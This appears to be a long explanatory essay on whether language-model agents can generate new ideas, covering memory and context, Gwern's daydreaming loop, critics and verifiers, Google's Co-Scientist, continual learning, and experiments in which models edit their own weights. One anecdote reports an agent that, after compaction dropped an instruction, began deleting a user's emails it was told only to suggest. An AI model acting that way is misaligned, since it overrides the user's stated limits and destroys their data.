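When a long task fills the context window, an agent can use compaction, or it can keep notes in files and start a new session that reads them. The new session can also check the current state of the work and the original instructions, without reading everything the previous session wrote.

Besides saving space, a fresh session makes a model less likely to continue a pattern from its own earlier text, because thousands of tokens of that text are no longer in the window. This is one reason why clearing the old text helped in Ono Filho's experiments. But if the notes omit the reason an approach failed, for example, the model may try it again in the next session. The notes can also contain a mistake that the model accepts in every later session.

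Outside feedback is probably more important than the form of the memory. If an agent runs a program and gets an error message, it receives text that the model did not write and that depends on what the program does. This gives the agent a reason to change something even if the model's own text was leading towards repetition. A goal also helps the agent decide which earlier results still matter and when to stop.

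Even in automated tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, Anthropic found that it entered the spiritual state within 50 turns about 13 percent of the time. In these tests, Claude was talking with another model, which may have given it less corrective feedback than a program that either works or doesn't.

Models can also lose a task by stopping too early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for documents of up to 500 chapters. When asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of seven, totaling 959 words, less than 5 percent of the requested length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections. Models did better on structured tasks such as writing a library of code, where their output was longer and varied less between attempts. These models date from 2024 and had to write everything in one go, so the figures are weak evidence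 about current agents. Still, the better results on structured tasks suggest that a clear format can help a model keep going.

METR measures progress on long tasks with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a horizon of several hours might finish such a task in minutes or take much longer. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't show whether a model can do a week of a person's work. The tasks also have a definite goal, so a long horizon is evidence of persistence and skill more than of originality.

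Some real projects have lasted longer than this. For example, the programmer Jarred Sumner used language models to help port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. Porting means rewriting software in another form while keeping its behaviour the same. It can involve many difficult technical decisions, but the old program shows what the new one has to do, and people can compare the two.

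That makes a port a good test of whether agents can stay coherent, but not of whether they keep having new ideas. An agent could spend 11 days solving problems with methods it already knew and still produce an excellent port. The agent in the ant-colony run chose its own problem and proposed something it considered new, but it couldn't test whether its idea worked.

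## Would a background process that combines memories supply new ideas?

A model could spend its idle time looking for connections between things it already knows. Gwern Branwen proposed this in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) in answer to Patel's question of why systems that know so much had not made a breakthrough. Gwern thinks models lack two things that human researchers have.

Gwern suggests that language models may fail to produce major new ideas because they lack two human abilities. The first is continual learning. Gwern compares a model with frozen weights to a person who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. Gwern concedes that this may be the whole explanation. The second is continual thinking, which people do even when they have no task. For example, the idea for the essay came to Gwern while writing about the look of video games.

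### How the loop would work

Gwern guesses that the brain searches its memories for interesting combinations in the background, and that only the interesting ones become conscious. Nobody has shown that it does (experiments find that breaks help a little, but not why). A program could work this way regardless:

1. Draw two notes at random from a store of facts.
2. Ask a model, called the generator, for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a hypothesis or an analogy.
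3. Ask a critic, which could be the same model with different instructions, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the result to the store if it scores well, and start again.

The developer could also train the model on the good results, which would give it some of the continual learning it lacks. The design relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

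Gwern thinks the loop only needs to combine notes in pairs. If an idea needs notes A, B and C, and some pair of them is interesting, the loop stores that combination as a new note and can later pair it with the third. The loop would miss an idea whose parts are interesting only when all of them are combined, such as a proof that needs three facts, no two of which are interesting without the third. Gwern guesses that such ideas are too rare to be worth searching for.

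Almost all pairs are useless, so the search takes a lot of computation. The essay gives two different guesses about how much, neither based on a measurement. Gwern first suggests a ratio of less than 20 to 1 as an upper bound, based loosely on people, but adds in the same sentence that a good solution might take 100 times more.

Few customers would pay even 20 times the price for an occasional insight. Gwern therefore expects AI companies to run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results. A competitor can copy a model by training on its answers, but couldn't easily copy the loop's ideas without knowing what to ask.

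### Would the ideas run out?

If the loop finds the easy ideas first, it might soon have nothing left to find. Gwern answers that every stored result can combine with everything already in the store, and cites a model of economic growth by Charles Jones in support.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats an idea as a recipe. Each recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, so there are *K* = 2*ᴺ* recipes. Each recipe's value is drawn at random from the same distribution, and only the best one counts. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof compared most combinations to chicken ice cream, meaning that they are possible but not worth making.

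Suppose the probability that a recipe's value exceeds *x* is e^(−*θx*), where *θ* controls how rare the very good recipes are. The best of *K* recipes then has a value of about

*Z* ≈ (log *K*) / *θ*.

Checking ten times as many recipes therefore adds only a fixed amount to the best value. But when *K* = 2*ᴺ*, log *K* is proportional to *N*, so the value of the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, that value also grows by 2 percent a year, even though good recipes keep getting harder to find.

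The result depends on how common very good recipes are. Growth keeps accelerating if they are somewhat more common, as in a lognormal distribution, but the best value rises by only a constant amount each year if they are rarer, as in a Gompertz distribution. Nobody knows which distribution describes ideas.

Jones's model supports a daydreaming loop less strongly than Gwern suggests, partly because it counts every possible set of ingredients, whereas the loop draws pairs. If the store grows from 10,000 to 20,000 notes, log *K* doubles when *K* counts every set, but rises by only 8 percent when *K* counts pairs. Storing good results lets the loop reach larger combinations, but only if every intermediate result passes the critic.

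Jones also assumes that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the value of every recipe that uses it, without mistakes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so this is an enormous amount of checking. And growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In the long run, *N* grows at the rate

*λg* / (1 − *φ*),

where *g* is population growth, *λ* reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and *φ* how much earlier results help later ones. If *g* is zero, ideas still arrive, but the growth rate falls towards zero. A loop with a fixed amount of computing would be in a similar position.

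### The critic matters more than the generator

An example with invented numbers shows how much a loop would depend on its critic. A store of 10,000 notes has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. If one pair in a million has a good link, there are about 50 good links. Suppose the generator proposes a link for every pair, and the critic passes 90 percent of the good links and 1 percent of the bad ones. The loop then returns 45 good links among about 500,000 bad ones. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person about four years of full-time work.

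If *p* is the share of pairs that hide a good link, *T* the share of good links that the critic passes, and *F* the share of bad ones that it passes, the good share of the output is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Good links passed | Bad links passed | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 45 | 500,000 | 0.009% |
| Critic passes every good link | 50 | 500,000 | 0.01% |
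| Good links ten times as common | 450 | 500,000 | 0.09% |
| Critic passes 1 bad link in 10,000 | 45 | 5,000 | 0.9% |
| Critic passes 1 bad link in a million | 45 | 50 | 47% |

A better generator would not help here, because this one already finds every good link. For about half the output to be good, the critic would have to approve only about one in a million bad links, instead of one in a hundred. Choosing better pairs, so that good links are ten times as common, would improve the output about as much as making the critic's false approvals ten times rarer.

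At 2,000 tokens a pair, the search takes about 100 billion tokens, or more than 2 billion for each good link. The next round could be much worse, because the feedback meant to keep producing ideas also spreads the critic's mistakes. If the loop stores everything the critic passed, it now has about 510,000 notes and 130 billion pairs, and fewer than one pair in a thousand consists of two sound notes.

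Taking a majority of several votes from the critic would fix this if its mistakes were random, but can make it worse if the same wrong answers keep fooling it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which 40 percent of the answers are right and the critic approves the same nine in ten of those every time. But 60 percent of the wrong answers each have a three-in-four chance of approval on any one vote, so a majority of many votes will almost always approve them. The share of approved answers that are right falls from 56 percent with one vote to 50 percent with many.

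Generating more candidates doesn't solve the problem either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that if a verifier ever approves wrong answers, repeated attempts can't raise accuracy above a fixed limit. The experiments used programming tasks, but the argument applies to any subject.

A proof checker almost never approves an invalid proof, so mathematics suits the loop better than most fields. But the checker only establishes that a proof is correct, so the loop would still need a critic to decide which theorems are interesting.

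If finding a good idea depends mostly on the critic's selection, people may also disagree about whether the generator had the idea. The programmer Sean Goedecke's *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* compares some research systems to a random number generator attached to a test for prime numbers. It will find primes, but nobody would call it clever. The comparison is a weaker objection to Gwern's loop, because the critic there is also a language model. If that critic could pick 45 good links out of 50 million pairs, most people would call that insight.

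### Attempts to build it

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke describes building a version of the loop with 2025 models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The models tended to produce vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, they might suggest touch screens that use the networked nature of fungi, without usefully explaining what that would mean.

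Even getting random facts was difficult, because the same request kept returning the same few facts. So Goedecke asked Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline at a time and combined the lists by hand. Filling the context window with poetry and other unrelated text, to imitate a mind half-thinking about several things, made no noticeable difference.

The loop worked better after Goedecke limited the notes to mechanisms and gave the models a specific problem. He chose a problem he knew well, because he had struggled to tell good ideas from bad ones in unfamiliar fields. The loop then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. This is one person's judgement of a prototype. His changes also moved the prototype away from Gwern's design, because the search was no longer purely random and he did much of the critic's job himself.

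In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, a programmer who goes by zby tested whether models released before mid-2025 could reinvent the daydreaming loop itself. The models wrote a draft and then an essay from a set of concepts zby had chosen, and other model calls scored the essays. Some of the best-scoring essays, by DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, described a generator, a critic and the feedback between them. But zby already knew the answer when choosing the concepts, so the models didn't have to pick the right few out of thousands, which is most of the difficulty.

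*Daydream // Residue* (2026) comes from a loop that runs on a schedule without a prompt. It samples saved articles, notes and its own earlier output, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. Most runs produce nothing, but the loop produced 18 short essays in ten days in May 2026. It can keep running and discard most of its output, but nobody has tested whether the essays contain ideas that a specialist would find new and useful.

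The best evidence on whether pairing concepts helps comes from *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), in which leaders of research groups rated project ideas that a model had written for them. Some ideas started from random pairs of concepts and others from pairs that the researchers predicted would attract many citations. There was no evidence that either kind of pair improved on a model that saw only the titles of the leader's papers. Ideas also tended to be less interesting when their concepts had many connections to others in the researchers' map of science. Because the judges were experts, these results count against random pairing. They don't rule the loop out, though, because it needs a few excellent ideas and could work even if the average idea were poor.

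Some other systems have stages named after sleep. *SCM* (2026) describes a memory system with a "REM dreaming" stage that wanders between stored concepts and links those it passes through. It might, for example, link a user's job in healthcare to an interest in hiking by way of physical fitness. The benchmark covers only facts the user stated outright, so it doesn't test the new links. *ReMIND* (2026) has a "wake" stage that gives a conventional answer to a prompt, a "dream" stage that answers with more randomness, and a judge that extracts new ideas for the wake model to rewrite.

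More randomness may change the wording without changing the ideas. Ono Filho also built a sampler that favoured less likely words as long as they were plausible. It roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences in the output that did not appear in the training text, but when used inside a loop, it made no detectable difference to the quality of the ideas.

A proposal from July 2026 would keep several independent processes running beside a main model, even when their work has nothing to do with its current task. One process might search for analogies, another watch for statistical anomalies, and a third retrieve old memories. While the main model designed a machine, one of them might detect a resemblance to an old failure and interrupt. This is broader than Gwern's idea because the processes don't have to combine pairs of notes. But they would also have to choose what deserves the main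 model's attention, and bad choices would distract it. The proposal has no results yet, but it suggests a sensible test in which two otherwise identical systems get the same long tasks and only one receives unrequested signals.

### Google's Co-Scientist

The system with the best laboratory evidence is Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini models. It keeps generating, criticising and combining ideas, as a daydreaming loop would, but it works towards a goal a scientist has set.

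*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system made up of several agents. A generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which simulated debates decide which of two hypotheses is better. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises when it wins. An evolution agent combines or revises the leading hypotheses, and the new versions also enter the tournament. Another agent summarises common faults and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions, so the system can improve during a run without any change to its weights.

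Ratings kept rising during runs on 203 research goals, but this is weak evidence that the ideas improved, because Gemini was judging its own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that tournaments and debates like these usually amount to one model grading another.

Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 goals, without knowing which system had written what. They gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. But its average rank among the four was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would average 2.5. Eleven goals are too few to conclude much from such a small difference.

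The laboratory results are more informative. In one study, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts picked five from its top 30 suggestions, and three of these inhibited leukaemia cells, though there was already some evidence for them. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells.

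In one type of leukaemia cell, KIRA6 halved growth at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-cancerous control cells. Two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive than the control, needing 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. Earlier research had studied the drug's target in this leukaemia, and Co-Scientist rated its own suggestion as only moderately novel. The suggestion looks like what Boden calls exploration.

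In another test, scientists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first, that the DNA interacts with the tails of different viruses. This idea is more impressive than trying a new drug on a known target, but the scientists had already identified a question with a good answer.

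People were involved in all of these studies. In the leukaemia work, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and experts spent about three hours choosing what to test. That is very little time for the result, but they made some of the most important decisions in those hours. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends claiming only that Co-Scientist produced candidates that, with expert guidance, received support in cell experiments.

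Gottweis and colleagues also tested how good the critic was. Without a search tool, the reflection agent gave already published ideas an average of 6.14 out of 10 for novelty. With one, it gave them 2.38. In another test, it scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 52 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. This rose to 60 percent when it had the summary of common faults. The system used Gemini 2.0, and newer models are probably better critics. Still, a critic like this would be hopeless at finding 50 good links among 50 million pairs.

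### Shared mistakes, ripe problems and long immersion

A critic that has read the same text as the generator may miss the same mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using language models for economic theory, warns that a false step in a proof will go unnoticed if both accept it. Gwern recognises that a search through millions of candidates will tend to find the ones that exploit the critic's weaknesses. An outside judge may therefore have to check results before the loop stores them.

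Co-Scientist's search tool shows that outside information can correct a critic. Experiments can correct more, because their results don't depend on a language model's mistakes, but they are slow. Co-Scientist's leukaemia study tested only eight drugs on their own. The objection is therefore much more serious in biology than in programming or mathematics, where a computer can run many of the tests quickly.

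Random pairing is also unlikely to pick out problems that have become solvable. Scientists often make progress because a new instrument or a puzzling result has made an old question answerable. One alternative is to start from a problem and search for something that might help. *TCA-SIR* (2026) does this by learning which abstract features of a problem to look for in other papers. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) breaks a problem into its persistent difficulties and looks for similar ones in distant fields.

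Gwern might answer that the least likely connections could be the most valuable, and that a dull pair can become interesting after the store of memories changes. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives some support for worrying about searches that people steer. It argues that a system inherits people's habits if it starts from ideas that come to them easily, and it proposes learning which combinations make sense but are unlikely to occur to researchers. A system could use this method while still working on a specific problem. Some such way of choosing pairs seems necessary, because few random pairs are likely to be any good.

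Human daydreaming usually follows long immersion in a subject, as it did for most of the physicists in the diary studies. A defender of the loop can reply that a model has been trained on far more text than any physicist has read, and that its stored memories could include months of notes and failed attempts on one problem.

But storing notes is different from learning from them. The generator considers only two notes at a time, whereas a physicist who has a stray thought on a bus can judge it using everything she has learned in years of work. Training the model on the loop's good results would bring it closer to doing this, provided the critic could keep the bad ones out.

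## Can a model build new knowledge without changing its weights?

A language model can keep collecting notes after its release, but the network that reads them doesn't change. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in 2026 that such a network can't build up a large body of new knowledge. People who disagree think that longer context windows, good notes or regular retraining could be enough. Several teams have found ways to change a model's weights after its original training, but so far they have mostly used them to help the model remember documents or stop repeating itself.

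### The sealed data centre

Byrnes starts with systems he considers clear cases of continual learning, such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had an algorithm for choosing the next move and a rule for permanently changing its weights so that later moves would be better. It started with random weights and reached an expert level without seeing any examples of good play. Byrnes thinks learning in the human brain belongs to the same broad category.

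Byrnes distinguishes between information and knowledge. If a user tells a model her favourite colour, the model gains information, which can be stored in a file. He uses "knowledge" to mean new ways of understanding the world, which a learner can then use to learn more. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert, and that no text in the context window could turn GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into GPT-5.

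Byrnes's main thought experiment borrows the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Amodei uses for the AI he expects. Byrnes imagines human geniuses living in a virtual reality, sealed off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects that they would develop entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doubts that language models with frozen weights would produce anything similar in the same time. But he thinks future models might match the humans over one minute, because people learn very little in a minute.

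Byrnes argues that more context wouldn't fix this. He supposes that someone writes a giant textbook about a science wildly different from anything in a model's training data, and that the whole book is put in the model's context window. He asks whether the model could then understand, criticise and extend the field, and answers "absolutely not".

People who were learning wrote much of a model's training text, but Byrnes argues that training on it does not give the model their ability to learn. In his example, a program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds of weight changes. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, learns to predict the program's next move at every stage of that learning. Its developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by following its own predictions. He argues that the transformer could not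 keep improving as the program did.

In symbols, the program improves by the rule

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*θ*ₜ, *e*ₜ),

where *θ*ₜ stands for its weights after *t* rounds, *e*ₜ for what happened in the latest round, and *U* for the learning algorithm. The frozen transformer has to choose its move as

*f*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ ; *φ*),

with the same weights *φ* every time. To match the program after a million rounds, it would need to work out the effect of a million uses of *U* from the record of play alone.

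An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could try every possible algorithm until it found *U*. Real training searches only the settings of one network and finds whichever comes closest. Byrnes adds that letting the transformer write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it moves makes no difference.

Byrnes thinks the same limit applies when models imitate people. A model may be good at imitating a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about.

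Byrnes claims only that a frozen network doesn't acquire continual learning by imitating learners. He leaves open whether some added system could provide it, and he doesn't conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

The sealed data centre is the weakest part of the argument because nobody can run the experiment. AlphaZero and the Atari program also learned from a score that was never wrong, and the geniuses would have no such score. They would have to check their ideas against one another's and against a virtual world, and after a century they might have produced elaborate mistakes as well as new sciences. So even if a new science requires changes to the weights, those changes may not be enough to produce one.

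### Hunches that don't fit in a file

The journalist Timothy Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by considering how experienced people work. He pasted part of an unpublished essay of his into ChatGPT. After nine paragraphs, it named him as the author but couldn't give a specific reason. Lee calls this implicit knowledge, which a person or a model can use but can't fully explain.

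Lee argues that models gain nearly all their implicit knowledge during training, so they only recognise writers whose work was common in the training text. He contrasts them with people, who keep gaining implicit knowledge. His own ideas often begin as hunches that he needs hours or days to put into words, and they draw on more than 20 years of reporting.

An agent that resets its context window can pass on only what it has written down. Lee compares this to an office staffed by a different temporary worker each week, who has professional training and the previous workers' notes. The office could probably run its reception desk this way, but not a research project that takes months. When Lee was an intern at Google in 2010, he read for weeks before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

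Lee admits that the comparison is unfair to models in one way, because they read in seconds what takes a person hours. Over thousands of rounds of reading, acting and writing notes, agents might make progress on fairly challenging problems. He still suspects that people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

An agent loses any hunch it can't put into words when it is reset, but if it saves the measurements that made it suspicious, it can read them in the next session and perhaps form the same suspicion. Scientists also inherit papers and data rather than one another's hunches, but they spend years as students working through this material, and their brains change as they do. Byrnes's textbook raises the question of whether a frozen model can manage with the material alone.

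### Longer windows, notes and retraining

Byrnes takes Amodei to think it at least possible that longer context windows alone would be enough. This would require a large change, since the limit for leading models has been about 1 million tokens for the last couple of years, according to Lee. Longer windows would reduce mistakes caused by compaction. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete them. Compaction dropped the second instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails. But longer windows don't answer the textbook argument, which applies even when the whole book fits in the window.

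A better reply is that models do learn from what is in their context window. They can pick up a new task from a few examples, and some researchers have conjectured that they do something close to Bayesian inference, which weighs possible explanations by how well they fit the evidence. Byrnes accepts that this learning can imitate a small number of weight changes. But he objects that Bayesian inference can only choose among explanations available to the model, and he thinks a wholly new science would be far outside that range.

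Some evidence goes against the imitation argument. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other programs learning small tasks, and reported that it could then improve at new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes is hesitant to accept this result as reported. Even if it is right, improvement on small tasks doesn't show that a frozen model could work out a new science.

The imitation argument also fits current models less well than it fits base models. Current models undergo further training by reinforcement learning, so they have learned partly by trial and reward, as AlphaZero did. But their weights are frozen after release too.

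In principle, a fixed network with unlimited notes could carry out any learning algorithm. When a computer learns to recognise faces, the changes happen in its memory, not its processor. A language model could likewise write out every weight of another network and calculate each change as text. This would be far too slow to be practical, but an agent with ordinary tools could write a training program and run it. Byrnes's argument allows for this. He says the practical way to find out what a learning algorithm would do after millions of steps is to run it, and that a system that runs it is no longer just imitating a learner.

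One of Byrnes's readers asked why an agent that records what it learns in a database doesn't count as learning continually. Such an agent might fill its database with the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered that people could call this continual learning if they liked, but it wasn't what he meant. The label matters less than whether an agent could produce those textbooks. If frozen models wrote a thousand correct textbooks, each building on the ones before, that would refute his prediction about the sealed data centre. He expects the models to get stuck once the new books depend on ideas too far from their training.

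New knowledge could also be kept outside the network in a graph of concepts instead of ordinary notes. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks fixed weights prevent language models from having truly new ideas by themselves. He wants to connect them to a graph that can change after release. His company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet with scales like a butterfly's wing. But when the reporter and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design, and scientists have published papers on such structures for decades. The example therefore doesn't show that the changing graph was necessary.

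Of these replies, only retraining involves changing the weights. A model works something out in its context window and writes it up, and the developer trains the next model on the text. The new model starts out knowing the result and has its whole context window free for the next step. This could also happen in a sealed data centre, if it had enough computing power for training. Byrnes says the learning would then come from the program that collects the text and changes the weights, and he takes no position on whether this approach would work.

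Anyone who tries this has to decide which of the model's ideas are worth learning, which is also the critic's problem in Gwern's loop. They also have to keep new learning from damaging what the model has already learned.

### Why new learning damages old knowledge

When a neural network trains on new material, it often gets worse at what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network stores different facts and skills in the same weights. Ordinary training moves the weights by a small step,

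*θ*′ = *θ* − *ηg*,

where *g* is the direction in which the error on the new material rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. If *L* is the error on the old material and *h* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, the step changes *L* to approximately

*L*(*θ*′) ≈ *L*(*θ*) − *η*(*g* · *h*).

The step improves old and new skills together when *g* and *h* point in similar directions, but it raises the old error when they point in opposite directions and *g* · *h* is negative. Nothing in the training step prevents this, because the step is computed only from the new material.

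Developers can avoid most of the problem by training again on old and new material together, but this is too expensive to do often. A cheaper method is to freeze the original weights and add a small number of new ones. The most common version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, changes a table of weights *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + *αBA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table, *A* is a short, wide one, and *α* sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they contain only 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. The pair is called an adapter, and removing it brings back the original model.

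### Turning a document into weights

Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, makes an adapter from a document in less than a second (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, *Doc-to-LoRA*, 2026).

It builds on a slower method called context distillation, in which two copies of a model answer the same questions about a document. Only one copy, the teacher, has the document in its context window. Training adjusts the other copy, the student, until its answers match the teacher's. In one test, making up questions and training on them took more than 100 seconds per passage.

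Charakorn and colleagues avoid the wait by training a second network, which takes as input the activity that a document produces inside the language model and outputs an adapter in one step. They trained it on many documents by comparing the adapted model's answers with those of a model that could see the document. It can then handle a new document without further training.

In the simplest test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text and asked Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights and a context window of 8,000 tokens, to find it. With an adapter made from the text, the model found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it reached 82.5 percent of its score with the passage in its context window. On questions that require facts from more than one article, it reached about 86 percent of its score with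 the articles in its context window, and making the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Distillation with 25 made-up questions reached 75 percent and took almost eight minutes.

Later work has mostly made the method more accurate or extended it to larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) applies it to a version of DeepSeek with 284 billion weights. Given the correct preceding text, the adapted model correctly predicted 84.9 percent of the next tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better answers than earlier methods of this kind, but worse than those of a model with the full text in view.

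These methods show that a model can quickly move information into weights. Byrnes's objection still stands, because the training rewards the adapted model for acting as though the document were in its context window. If a model can't understand the alien textbook with every page in that window, copying the model's behaviour into an adapter won't help. Byrnes called Doc-to-LoRA a cool idea but said it wasn't continual learning in his sense.

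Doc-to-LoRA also processes the parts of a long text separately and puts the resulting adapters side by side. The second network never compares one part with another, so the language model has to make any connections between them when it answers a question. An expert who reads a new paper is more likely to notice at once that it contradicts an old one.

### Memories that change at different speeds

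Google researchers want learning to be part of how a model normally runs. They start from the contrast between a standard model's two kinds of memory. The context window changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to amnesia, as Gwern does.

*Nested Learning* (November 2025), by members of the same group, proposes a range of memories between these extremes. It describes a way of building models and an example called Hope. Text passes through a chain of blocks, and each block updates its weights on its own schedule. One block might update every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand. A fast block picks up new material quickly but soon overwrites it, while a slow block changes less and retains material for longer.

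This delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Hope has a fixed number of weights, so it eventually has to overwrite old material with new. Behrouz and colleagues therefore add periods of "sleep", when the model takes in little or no new text and reorganises what it has learned. Google announced the method on 27 October 2026, but the paper had been public since June and an earlier version since September 2025.

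Sleep starts with consolidation, which moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one just before the fast block changes:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, until a model with the update behaves like the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

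The model writes its own training text for step 3, since it has no outside data while asleep. The older weights in the slower block stay fixed during this training, so the new material doesn't overwrite them. But the model needs spare capacity for each new set of weights.

A second stage, called dreaming, is meant to improve the model. The model writes several practice texts about something it has recently read. While it writes, the software switches on randomly chosen parts of the network that normally deal with other subjects, which is intended to help the text connect different subjects. The software keeps the texts that seem likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones. It trains a separate copy of the model on each text and tests the copy on a task. If the copy does better than before, the model gets a reward for writing that text.

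Most of this stage comes from SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) in which a model writes its own training examples and instructions for using them. Google's version adds the random mixing and the filter, and runs consolidation first to reduce forgetting.

The first tests of consolidation used a sorting task in which new categories kept arriving and the model had to remember the old ones. Hope with consolidation did better than Hope alone and several other methods on all three sets of texts. More consolidation stages also improved Hope's answers about long documents. According to Search Engine Journal, Google reports that a model learned to translate several new languages in turn with almost no loss on the earlier ones. Consolidation's lead over SEAL was smaller in a test of facts from single passages, at 48.9 percent correct against 46.7.

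The largest models in these experiments had about 8 billion weights. Search Engine Journal found no report of how much computing a period of sleep takes, and no replication by an outside team. Another paper also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Sangyun Lee, McLeish and colleagues, uses a different method, which converts recent text into persistent weights before clearing it from the context window. This method is mainly for handling long texts, and its tests include controlled synthetic tasks.

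Dreaming resembles Gwern's daydreaming loop, since both combine unrelated material and keep some of the results. But Gwern's loop looks for ideas that are interesting in themselves, whereas a dream is rewarded for improving the model's score on an existing task. A dream could therefore contain a new scientific idea and get no reward. The published tests measure memory and accuracy, so they can't show whether any dream contained such an idea.

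### Models that edit weights directly

In two experiments in November 2026, language models changed a network's weights without training. They examined the weights, worked out which ones caused a problem, and wrote code to change them.

On 2 November Takehi and colleagues at MIT published an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edited a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion weights. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reports that Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights and raised the small model's score on 500 maths problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Most of the gain came from removing a fault that made the small model repeat itself and never finish its answers, so the model had not learned any new mathematics. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) supports this explanation by reporting that Astra couldn't improve a small Google model that rarely repeats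 itself.

Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model do this to itself in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They used a version of Qwen with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could write code to edit a copy of the weights and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or examine its internal activity. The software blocked ordinary training.

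In one session, the model noticed that almost all its finished answers were right but that most answers ran out of space. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction *u* that separated the two. Removing this direction from late layers of the network made the results worse. The model then looked at earlier layers and changed two tables of weights in layer 8 to

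*W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*,

which weakens their output along *u* by 5 percent. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

The researchers then ran eight sessions with an extra check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model submitted three edits and withdrew or abandoned the rest:

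| Session | Accuracy on the 490 problems | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | +0.5 points |
| 2 | 61.3% | +4.0 points |
| 8 | 63.8% | +6.6 points |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be luck. The researchers fixed the test in advance and reported all eight sessions. The best session, like the MIT edit, mostly helped the model finish its answers. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

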